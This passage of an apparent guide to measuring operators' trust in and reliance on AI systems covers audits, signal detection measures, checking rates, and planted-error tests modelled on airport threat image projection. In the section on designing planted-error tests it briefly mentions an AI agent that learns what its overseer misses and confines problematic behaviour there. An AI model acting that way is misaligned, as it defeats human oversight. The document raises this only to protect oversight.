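An operator's forecast for the next 100 outputs should be compared with the audited rate, because 100 outputs are too few to measure reliability well. A system that is right 96% of the time will often get anywhere from 92 to 99 of them right by chance. The audit also has a margin of error. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the estimated range for reliability was 94.8% to 96.7%, so a forecast of 96 would fit the audit and a forecast of 99 would be too high.

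For very reliable systems, it is better to ask how many errors the operator expects in the next 1,000 or 10,000 outputs, since an operator could answer "99 out of 100 correct" whether they expected an error rate of 1% or 0.6%. Operators should also answer before they see the latest audit, or they may repeat its result. The organisation can also ask operators how many of the next 100 wrong outputs they would catch, and compare the answer with their measured catch rate.

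A forecast measures only part of trust, because it leaves out whether the operator thinks the system might deceive them or do serious harm. Some of the checklist's distrust items cover these concerns.

### Trust scores and behaviour among Army aviators

Even an accurate measure of trust may not predict what operators do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators. Each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, handling four tasks at once. Automation was available for every task and was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

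The researchers measured trust in three ways. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust). After each trial, they completed the 12-item checklist about their trust in the automation they had just used (state trust). The simulator also logged when they turned automation on, whether they did so unprompted, and how long they left it running.

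Aviators who were more trusting in general gave higher checklist scores, by about 1.4 points in total for each extra point of trait trust, but the 95% confidence interval runs from barely above 0 to about 2.7. Neither questionnaire significantly predicted how long the aviators left automation running, whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they followed prompts to use it.

The task and the workload did predict whether aviators used automation. They turned it on unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

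The aviators also didn't use automation significantly more when it was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. That could have been a sensible judgment, since the aviators scored better overall when they used automation more. Five busy minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference.

This study's null results are weak evidence that trust and use are unrelated. With only 17 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship between trait trust and use. They also don't report whether checklist scores differed between the 70% and 90% trials, which would show whether stated trust tracked reliability. Still, together with the TOAST result, the study is a good reason for organisations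 to log reliance directly when they can, rather than infer it from a questionnaire.

### Why self-assessed calibration is not calibration

An alternative to the audit is to ask operators whether their trust is appropriate. Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea for *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. Participants chose a system they had used and judged whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could tell when to trust it. Rehman states that this measures perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration.

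People who trusted their system more also rated themselves as better calibrated, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. Real calibration wouldn't generally rise with trust, because when people already overtrust a system, trusting it more makes their calibration worse. We would expect this pattern if people who are confident in a system are also confident in their judgment of it.

Experience doesn't correct this, because operators don't know about the errors they miss. Operator B in the earlier example could sincerely report that the system had almost never failed. Similarly, programmers can miss defects and still report high confidence in their work.

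### When to ask, and how often

Questionnaires are most useful for explaining a change that has already appeared in operators' behaviour. Suppose rejections double after an update. If the operators' forecasts have fallen from 96 to 85, they think the system has got worse, and an audit can check whether they are right. If their forecasts haven't changed, the cause is probably something else, such as a new rule that makes operators personally liable for errors. A short open question about which outputs they have stopped trusting, and why, will often help narrow down the cause.

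Operators' forecasts of the system's accuracy can also reveal under-trust before it becomes a habit. An operator who distrusts a system may avoid it or quietly redo its work by hand, leaving few logged decisions to analyse. An organisation can collect a forecast without any logged decisions, even before the operator's first day with the system. If new operators expect 70 correct outputs in 100 and audits find 96, the organisation can show them the audits and let them check a sample themselves. Forecasts are less dependable for finding over-trust, because an operator can give an accurate forecast and still fail to check the system's outputs.

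Most organisations can reasonably ask operators for one forecast and the three S-TIAS items before first use, and then once per monthly or quarterly audit period. Using TOAST or the full checklist once or twice a year is probably enough. Operators should answer at the end of a shift, since questions between cases are more likely to affect the next decision. The dates should be fixed in advance, because surveys sent after every bad incident will mostly record reactions to those incidents. Managers who want to study those reactions can add an extra round and analyse it separately. They should also keep individual answers out of performance reviews, or operators will learn to give the answers they think are safe instead of reporting how much they trust the system.

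Asking more often may not reveal much more, because small changes in trust scores are mostly noise. Individual scores in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. If operators' scores correlate at 0.7 from one month to the next, the average change among 20 operators has a margin of error of about 0.45 points. A team that size could not distinguish a fall of 0.2 points in one month from chance, but it could detect a decline that continued at that rate for several months.

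## Measuring reliance from what operators do

A log of an operator's decisions shows how often they rely on a system. To find out whether they rely on it at the right times, an organisation has to match those decisions with an audit of which outputs were correct.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an operator handles 1,000 outputs in the first quarter of a year, and an audit finds that 900 were right and 100 were wrong.

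| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 855 | 40 |
| Operator rejects | 45 | 60 |

Operators approved 40 of the 100 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 40%. They did not approve 45 of the 900 correct outputs, an under-reliance rate of 5%. The top row adds up to 895 approvals out of 1,000 outputs, an approval rate of 89.5%.

An operator who watches an agent work continuously doesn't accept or reject outputs one by one. Auditors can still fill in the table by sampling the agent's actions and deciding which ones the operator should have stopped. An action counts as a missed error if the operator stepped in too late to prevent the harm.

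### Discrimination and bias toward accepting

By the third quarter, the system is still 90% reliable, but the operator accepts 98% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones. The operator may have become more willing to accept any output, or worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on unclear evidence, gives a separate estimate of each change.

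The theory assumes that every output gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs seem sounder than wrong ones on average, but the impressions overlap, and the operator accepts any output that seems sound enough to pass a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the operator leans toward accepting.

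If H is the share of correct outputs the operator accepts and F is the share of wrong outputs they accept, then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.645 and 40% becomes −0.253. In the first quarter, d′ is 1.645 + 0.253, or about 1.90.

| | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (H) | 95% | 98% |
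| Wrong outputs accepted (F) | 40% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 89.5% | 96.2% |
| Residual failure rate | 4% | 8% |
| d′ | 1.90 | 1.21 |
| c | −0.70 | −1.45 |

The operator became both more lenient and less discriminating. If d′ had stayed at 1.90, an operator lenient enough to accept 98% of correct outputs would have accepted about 56% of wrong ones. Greater leniency therefore explains about 16 points of the rise in over-reliance, and worse discrimination explains the other 24. A warning about the consequences of missed errors might make the operator stricter, but they would also reject more correct outputs. Raising d′ requires giving the operator better evidence about each output or more time to examine it.

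Operator B in the earlier example, who accepted 90% of outputs whether they were right or wrong, has a d′ of zero. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, taken together, had a d′ of about 1.0.

d′ can change even when the operator doesn't. Suppose 60 of the system's 100 errors are obvious and the operator catches them all, while the other 40 are subtle and the operator misses them all. An update then removes the obvious errors. Over-reliance rises from 40% to 100% and d′ falls sharply, although the operator works as before and the same 40 errors get through. Comparisons over time need errors of similar difficulty, which is one reason to plant known errors.

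These measures are also no more precise than the audit behind them. In the earlier audit of 10,000 outputs, the operator's d′ is about 2.7, but uncertainty about missed errors alone gives a range of about 2.2 to 3.4. A fall of 0.3 in one month would therefore be little evidence of a real change. If the audit finds no missed errors, the formula gives an infinite d′, so analysts usually add half a case to each cell of the table before calculating it.

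### How lenient an operator should be

A more lenient criterion can be the right response to a better system. Let r be the system's reliability, and let k be the cost of accepting a wrong output divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. In the standard model, the cheapest criterion is:

- best c = ln[k(1 − r)/r] / d′

At 90% reliability and a d′ of 1.90, the first-quarter criterion of −0.70 is best for someone who considers a missed error 2.4 times as bad as a needless rejection. If reliability rises to 98% and nothing else changes, the best criterion moves to about −1.59. The operator should then accept 74% of wrong outputs, up from 40%. Despite this increase in over-reliance, the residual failure rate falls from 4% to 1.5% because the system makes so few errors. An organisation that judged this operator by over-reliance alone would penalise them for adjusting sensibly to a more reliable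 system.

In the third quarter of the example, though, reliability had not risen, so nothing about the system justified the greater leniency.

High stakes shift the criterion the other way, towards rejecting outputs. If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a needless rejection, an operator with a d′ of 1.90 should reject about half of the correct outputs from a 90% reliable system. Few organisations would tolerate that much wasted work. Giving the operator more time with each output would usually make more sense, because it should raise d′.

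### Comparing the operator with their own first answer

Accepting a correct output isn't always reliance, because the operator may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. Only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree count toward their two measures:

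- relative AI reliance = the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, when the AI was right and the person was at first wrong
- relative self-reliance = the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, when the AI was wrong and the person was at first right

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The system gets 90% right, the operator alone would get 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated.

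| Before the operator sees the advice | Cases | After the operator sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | Keeps the right answer in all 720 |
| System right, operator wrong | 180 | Switches to the right answer in 144 |
| System wrong, operator right | 80 | Keeps the right answer in 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 20 |

Relative AI reliance is 144 of 180, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 40 of 80, or 50%. The ordinary two-by-two table would show the operator accepting 96% of correct outputs, but in most of those cases the operator had already reached the same answer. An operator who ignored the system completely would still appear to accept 80% of its correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a respectable d′ of 1.68.

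Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 online participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI's advice came with highlighted words to explain it, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a borderline significant change (p = 0.05), and relative self-reliance barely changed (69%).

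The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this is doubtful. Participants without explanations kept their answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, so they switched 28% of the time, almost as often as they did for correct advice (30%). They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds, whatever the advice. With explanations, they switched 31% of the time for wrong advice and 39% for correct advice, which suggests they could tell the two apart slightly better. Both measures are therefore needed to interpret either one. The task was also very hard, since participants' first answers were right only about 55% of the time.

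Collecting a first answer roughly doubles the operator's work, so most organisations could do it only on a random sample of cases. It also isn't possible for every task, since operators won't write a whole program just to compare it with an agent's. Operators who have committed to an answer might also defend it. Fogliato and colleagues compared people who answered before seeing an AI's prediction with people who saw the prediction alongside the question, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues caution against concluding that the two procedures are equivalent, because the best achievable score differed between the groups.

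### The cost of relying in the wrong cases

An organisation can use the same 1,000 cases to compute the reliance loss and discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues define. The system alone scores 90%. An operator who chose the right side in all 260 disagreements would score 98%, so the operator can add at most 8 points.

The operator sided with the system in 184 of the 260 disagreements, close to the ideal of 180. The best possible score for someone who sides with it 184 times is 97.6%, so the reliance loss is 0.4 points out of 8, or 0.05. The operator's actual score was 90.4%, so the discrimination loss is 7.2 points out of 8, or 0.90. Raising or lowering this operator's trust in the system would barely improve their score, because they already rely on it about the right amount but often in the wrong cases.

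This separation helps explain two earlier findings that seem to conflict, because poor discrimination can produce both. Teams of people and AIs often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should rely on the AI more. But when researchers examined the mistakes, they found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong AI answers, which suggests that they should rely on it less.

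Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt far more. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust.

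They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was consistently better than the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by combining the participants' judgments with the AI's. If an organisation finds the same in its own audits, it should ask whether the operator's review adds any protection before trying to improve the operator's trust.

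The main difficulty is estimating the ideal score. Nearly every review or legal question is unique, so researchers can't use repeated cases to learn how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues get an upper limit by assuming that the details of each case determine the correct answer, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which can be higher than anyone could achieve, but they report that their conclusions also held with the lower limit.

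### How often an operator should check

An operator who checks less than before may still be checking enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued that observers should compare an operator's checking with the optimal sampling rate, which is how often an ideal operator would check. Constant checking is the wrong standard because each check takes time and effort. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor design.

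A simple model shows how the optimum changes with reliability. Suppose an agent goes wrong at random, λ times an hour on average, and each fault costs L per hour until the operator looks and finds it. If each look costs k, the cheapest time between looks is approximately:

- T = √(2k / λL)

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, the agent goes wrong once every 50 hours, and each hour that a fault goes unnoticed adds 200 minutes of repair. The operator should then check about once an hour. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to two hours. An operator who switches to that interval has adjusted correctly, but checking only every six hours would be too little. Even with hourly checks, a fault runs for half an hour on average before the operator finds it, so a single late catch is not evidence of carelessness.

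The optimal rate is very hard to define rigorously when someone is supervising a system, as the aviation safety reference SKYbrary notes. An audit can estimate how often the agent fails, but people will disagree about how large a loss each fault causes. Because of the square root, misjudging that loss by a factor of four changes the best interval only by a factor of two. An organisation can therefore compute a range and look for operators who fall well outside it. The loss should include harm to customers, patients or the public. Otherwise a rate that suits a busy operator could look optimal even though the errors harm other people.

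Comparing operators with an optimum can change our conclusions about them. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a model of this kind to earlier data from a flight simulation with one automated task. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the explanation that they had grown complacent.

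When an operator checks too little, the reason still matters. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived and tolerated it. The forecasts described earlier can help distinguish the two. An operator who expects one fault in 200 hours when audits find one in 50 has misjudged the risk. An operator whose forecast is accurate may be accepting the risk, or may have no time to check.

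### An experiment with 36 programmers

An operator can check an AI's work and still not examine the part that is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of them with intermediate Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

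There were 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%) and missed it in 43.

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got:

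| Step | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automated checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following all of these steps. Counting any extra check as oversight would put the oversight rate at 92%, more than twice the real catch rate. Some participants also asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which adds activity to the log without adding an independent judgment of what might be wrong.

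Participants' confidence gave little warning of misses. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed three more, but their confidence was no better calibrated in the second round.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. Finding a defect may make people feel thorough, so this doesn't prove that the rating could have predicted the catch.

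Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Diagnosing and fixing a defect takes time, which probably explains part of the difference. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%). Software that treats not typing as inattention could therefore penalise the people who are reading most carefully.

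Eye tracking added little. Overall, participants' eyes came to rest less often on tasks where they caught the defect, at 147 times a minute compared with 167. But among the 16 who caught one defect and missed one, their eyes came to rest about 7 more times a minute on the task where they caught it. The pulse signal from the tracking glasses was too noisy to use. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably differ between correct and defective code, or between caught and missed defects. On this evidence, organisations have little reason to monitor their operators in these ways.

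A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The difference was just significant (p = 0.046) and remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the two rates come from 12 and 6 participants, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Even if the tasks were independent, the plausible ranges would be about 29% to 71% and 0.2% to 41%.

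The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although participants did extra checking on about 91% of tasks in both rounds. Their checks became more useful, perhaps because of practice or the feedback between rounds. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

The type of defect mattered even more. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but caught a scheduling defect, in which the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, in only 1 of 12. If an agent's errors shifted from the first kind to the second, its operators would appear to have stopped checking.

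The 39% catch rate shouldn't be applied to working developers. The exercises were short and low-stakes, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of them, far more often than most operators would expect at work. The study is much better evidence about which signals distinguish catches from misses.

### What approval rates, review times and edits can show

Most organisations already log approvals, review times and edits, and would like to use these records instead of an audit. None of these records is enough to calculate the share of AI errors that operators catch, but each can rule out some possibilities about how operators rely on the AI.

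An approval rate higher than the system's reliability proves that the operator is accepting some wrong outputs. In the third quarter of the earlier example, the operator approved 96.2% of outputs from a system that was right 90% of the time. Even if the operator approved every correct output, at least 6.2% of all outputs were wrong and accepted. Over-reliance, the share of wrong outputs that were accepted, was therefore at least 62%, and this can be calculated without examining individual decisions. An approval rate no higher than the system's reliability doesn't prove that errors are being caught, as operator B's 90% approval rate showed. A rise in approvals for one type of case, with no change in reliability, is also a good reason to bring the next audit forward.

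A very short review time can show that a proper review didn't happen, since nobody can read a 900-word summary in ten seconds. But an operator who keeps the summary open for ten minutes may have stepped away, and an expert may need only a minute to find the one paragraph that could be dangerous. The share of reviews that are too short to be real is therefore more useful than the average review time, which a few long absences can distort.

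Edits are harder to interpret. If an operator used to make three changes per document and now makes one, the drafts may have improved or the operator may have stopped reading them. A reviewer can separate error corrections from wording changes, and can check a random sample of the documents the operator didn't edit. If those documents contain no more errors than unedited documents did before, the drafts have probably improved. Edits can also introduce errors, so the reviewer should check the final version as well as the draft.

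Logs are more useful when they record steps that could have exposed an error, such as opening a cited source or testing a refund. For each wrong output an audit finds, the auditor can then see how far the operator got in checking it, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. An operator who never opened the source may need more time or a reason to look, while one who misread it needs help interpreting the evidence and would gain little from a rule requiring more checks.

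## Planting known errors to test whether operators still check

Suppose an AI system gets one output in 1,000 wrong, and an operator reviews 2,000 outputs a month. The operator sees about two errors a month, which is too few to measure what share of errors they catch. An operator who checks the same way every month could catch one of two errors in one month and both in the next, moving the measured rate from 50% to 100%. Measuring the rate also requires finding the errors the operator missed, and auditors who re-examine a random 500 of the month's outputs have only about a one in four chance of seeing any particular miss.

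An organisation can avoid both problems by planting known, harmless errors in the operator's normal work to see whether the operator catches them. At one planted error per 100 outputs, this operator meets 20 a month, and nobody has to search for the misses. If the operator catches 80 of the first 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate on planted errors is about 71% to 87%. The system would take more than four years to produce 100 errors of its own.

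In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend testing people who supervise AI agents with planted errors, which they call canaries. They argue that long use of automation weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs. Canaries still work when that happens because they don't depend on the operator's own judgement in the moment. They describe a missed canary as "direct evidence of degraded judgement" and suggest it could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining.

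A single miss is weak evidence that an operator has stopped checking, because an operator who normally catches 80% of planted errors will miss one in five even when fully alert. One miss may justify a break, since a break takes little time, but retraining should wait until the operator's catch rate has clearly fallen below its usual level.

### Designing the test

The errors should come from the system's real failures, including those that operators missed. If staff collect only the errors that operators reported, the library of planted errors will lack the kinds that are hardest to catch. For a legal research tool, a good planted error might be a real case cited for a point it doesn't support, copied from a mistake an audit found. The mix of errors strongly affects the catch rate. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with programmers, a library of only refund defects would have given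 a catch rate of 75%, and a library of only scheduling defects 8%. An organisation should therefore report catch rates by type of error, or weight the types by how often they occur in audits.

Each planted error also has to be harmless if the operator approves it. The software should stop every planted output from taking effect, even if the planting program crashes. For example, the operator might see an agent's request to delete a customer's files, with the delete command disconnected. Some errors are too dangerous to plant in live work. A wrong drug dose in a real patient's record could mislead a second clinician before anyone removes it, so that test needs an invented patient.

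The software should choose the positions of the planted errors at random. If they appear at regular intervals, an operator who has just caught one can relax until the next is due. The errors should also vary in difficulty, because a test with only obvious errors can't distinguish a careful operator from one who skims.

Before the test starts, the organisation has to decide what counts as catching an error. An operator who rejects an output because of its formatting hasn't caught the false citation inside it. Asking operators for a short reason, or for the location of the fault, shows whether they found the planted error. The log should also record the type of error, the version of the system and how long the operator had been working.

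Records of which planted errors operators missed should be kept from the AI, and out of its training data, as well as from curious colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine problematic behaviour to those areas, and these records would show the agent where they are.

Finally, the software notifies the operator of the planted error and restores the original output. The operator then has to review that output as a new case, since it may contain a real error.

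### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used this method for more than 20 years to test the screeners who examine X-ray images of baggage. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In threat image projection, or TIP, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the real bag further. Some systems instead show a complete recorded image of another bag with a threat inside. Staff can check these images for realism in advance, but this method only works where the screener can't see the actual bags.

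The European Union's aviation security rules, which the UK retained after leaving, contain a design that an organisation could adapt for AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires that screeners get no sign that an artificial threat is coming. Threats must appear in varied positions, and the airport must be able to set how often they appear. The library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same combined image twice within 12 months. Screeners log in individually, and the software must be able to store their results for at least 12 months. Only authorised people may manage the system, and an administrator is responsible for its settings.

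At many European airports, screeners whose results fall below a minimum score must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps its target secret and requires remedial training for anyone who falls below it in a given month. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Running such a programme has proved difficult. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the TSA switched TIP off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results. Realistic plants can also be harder to produce for new scanners that make three-dimensional images, as Wang, Megherbi and Breckon explain in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible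 Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. An organisation that replaces its AI system could have the same trouble, since its old plants may not resemble the new system's errors. It should prepare new plants before the change, because operators need testing most while they are learning how the new system fails.

### Whether TIP scores predict real detection

Real bombs are so rare that nobody can compare screeners' TIP scores with how often they catch real ones. The best available comparison is with covert tests, in which testers carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such comparison. It covers 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests.

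Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the TIP score multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by about 1.5. For a screener with the average pass rate of 79%, that would mean a rise to about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of the items in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to catch 90% of actual threats.

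They also examined how consistently the score separates stronger screeners from weaker ones. Their measure is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences, not luck. If a score based on some number of plants has consistency r, then a score based on k times as many has a consistency of:

- kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

About 100 planted images gave a consistency of 0.7 in the earlier years. The formula gives a predicted consistency of 0.82 for 200 images and 0.90 for 400. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted their data well. They cite advice that a test should reach at least 0.8 if its results have consequences for individuals.

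Over the four years, though, the test became less informative. In the last six months, it took 324 images to reach 0.8, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. Average scores had risen so high that screeners differed little in their scores. Screeners may have become better at finding threats or may have learned the images, and the data can't show which. At least 10% of the images changed each year, which may not have been enough. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

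Harder planted errors lower the catch rate even if the operators haven't changed, so catch rates from before and after a change in difficulty can't be compared directly. An organisation can run the old and new planted errors side by side for a few months and adjust for the difference in difficulty.

TIP scores also ignore false alarms, so someone who rejected every bag would score 100%. The airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of them for good reasons such as oversized liquids, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate how well screeners distinguished threats from harmless bags. An organisation that measures how often AI operators catch planted errors also needs to measure under-reliance, or how often they reject correct outputs, using either audits or planted outputs it knows are correct.

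### Plants that operators can recognise

Some screeners say they can spot TIP images because the images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images. About 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The figure was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

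A screener who learns to look for these flaws could score well and still miss a real bomb. But the effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images in a simulated task. Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find. Removing this flaw from every image would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to only 12.8%. The estimate doesn't cover guns left in implausible places, which may inflate scores by more.

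Operators may be able to spot a planted paragraph in AI output by its slightly different style, an unusual delay before it arrives or a missing entry in the agent's activity log. An organisation can test for such clues by asking colleagues outside the programme to sort 50 planted errors from 50 natural ones. If they score well above the 40 to 60 correct answers that guessing would usually produce, operators could learn to recognise the plants too.

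Planted errors can also be too easy to catch without looking artificial. Over a year, audits may find enough natural errors across a whole team to compare its catch rates for planted and natural errors. If the team catches 85% of planted errors and 60% of natural ones, the planted errors are too easy, and adding more of them won't help. The TSA may replace test images that nearly everyone catches, and it reassesses those that people often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. Reassessing often-missed errors needs care, because an error that most operators miss may be the kind that gets through in real work.

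### Warnings among colleagues

Staff at US airports have undermined covert tests several times by warning one another. At San Francisco airport, a private screening company used surveillance cameras to follow testers through the building and told screeners before they arrived. AviationPros' *Airport screeners alerted to inspectors* reports that this went on between August 2003 and May 2004, according to the Homeland Security Department's inspector general. In April 2006, a TSA official e-mailed staff about a secret test at Jacksonville airport and described the testers' appearance. Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that TSA officials had compromised the test.

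Operators can find out about a test even if nobody deliberately warns them. In 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had run at 40 airports, and screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. The TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The local scores therefore probably overstated how well screeners performed.

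Software can make operators' warnings to each other less useful by giving each operator different planted errors at different times. If the first few operators to see a planted error catch it 60% of the time and later ones catch it 90% of the time, operators are probably talking about it, and the organisation should retire that error. The people who run the tests should not report to the manager whose team is being tested, since that manager has a reason to want good scores.

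### How planting changes the catch rate

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute it to a change in how willing people are to report a target. Airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly to counteract this, by making threat images more common. But planting errors to test operators also makes them more likely to spot errors, so the test changes the behaviour it measures.

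If the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants an error in one output in 100, an operator meets about 11 errors per 1,000 outputs, 10 of them planted. Errors have become 11 times as common. The signal detection model described earlier gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the operator's discrimination, d′, is 2.5, and they consider a missed error 100 times as bad as a needless rejection. They then adjust their threshold for accepting outputs to whatever is cheapest at the error rate they experience:

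| | No planting | One plant per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 outputs | 1 | 11 |
| Catch rate | 63% | 90% |
| Correct outputs rejected, per 1,000 outputs | 15 | 112 |

The test would give a catch rate of 90% for an operator who catches 63% of errors when none are planted. The operator is equally able to tell right from wrong outputs in both columns, but is less willing to accept an output when errors are planted. Real operators won't adjust this neatly, so the size of the gap is only illustrative, but its direction is likely to be right.

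The 90% figure is a fair estimate of how the operator works, at least for errors like the planted ones, as long as planting continues permanently at the same rate. If the organisation plants errors for only one month a year, or stops after deployment, the figure doesn't apply to the months without planting.

In this example, permanent planting stops about 0.27 more real errors per 1,000 outputs but causes 97 more needless rejections. The operator would accept only 27 needless rejections for that benefit. Planting looks counterproductive here because of the model's assumption that the operator had already adjusted perfectly to rare errors. It can be worthwhile when operators have become more lenient than the risks justify, which is the usual reason for planting errors.

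To estimate what the catch rate would be with no planted errors, an organisation can randomly assign operators to different planting rates, such as one per 100, one per 300 and one per 1,000 outputs. If the catch rate falls as planted errors become rarer, the trend gives a rough idea of what it would be with none. At one per 1,000, planting only doubles the error rate. Each operator would then see just two planted errors a month, but a team of 50 would see 100, which is enough to estimate the team's catch rate, though not any one person's.

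Frequent planted errors may also change how operators react to real ones. Someone who has caught ten planted errors may assume that the eleventh error is a test too, and reject it without telling anyone that the system has failed. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no artificial threat, so they recommend keeping covert tests with real items. Operators of AI systems should report every error in the same way, and someone should investigate any error that no message identifies as planted.

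### Consent and consequences for operators

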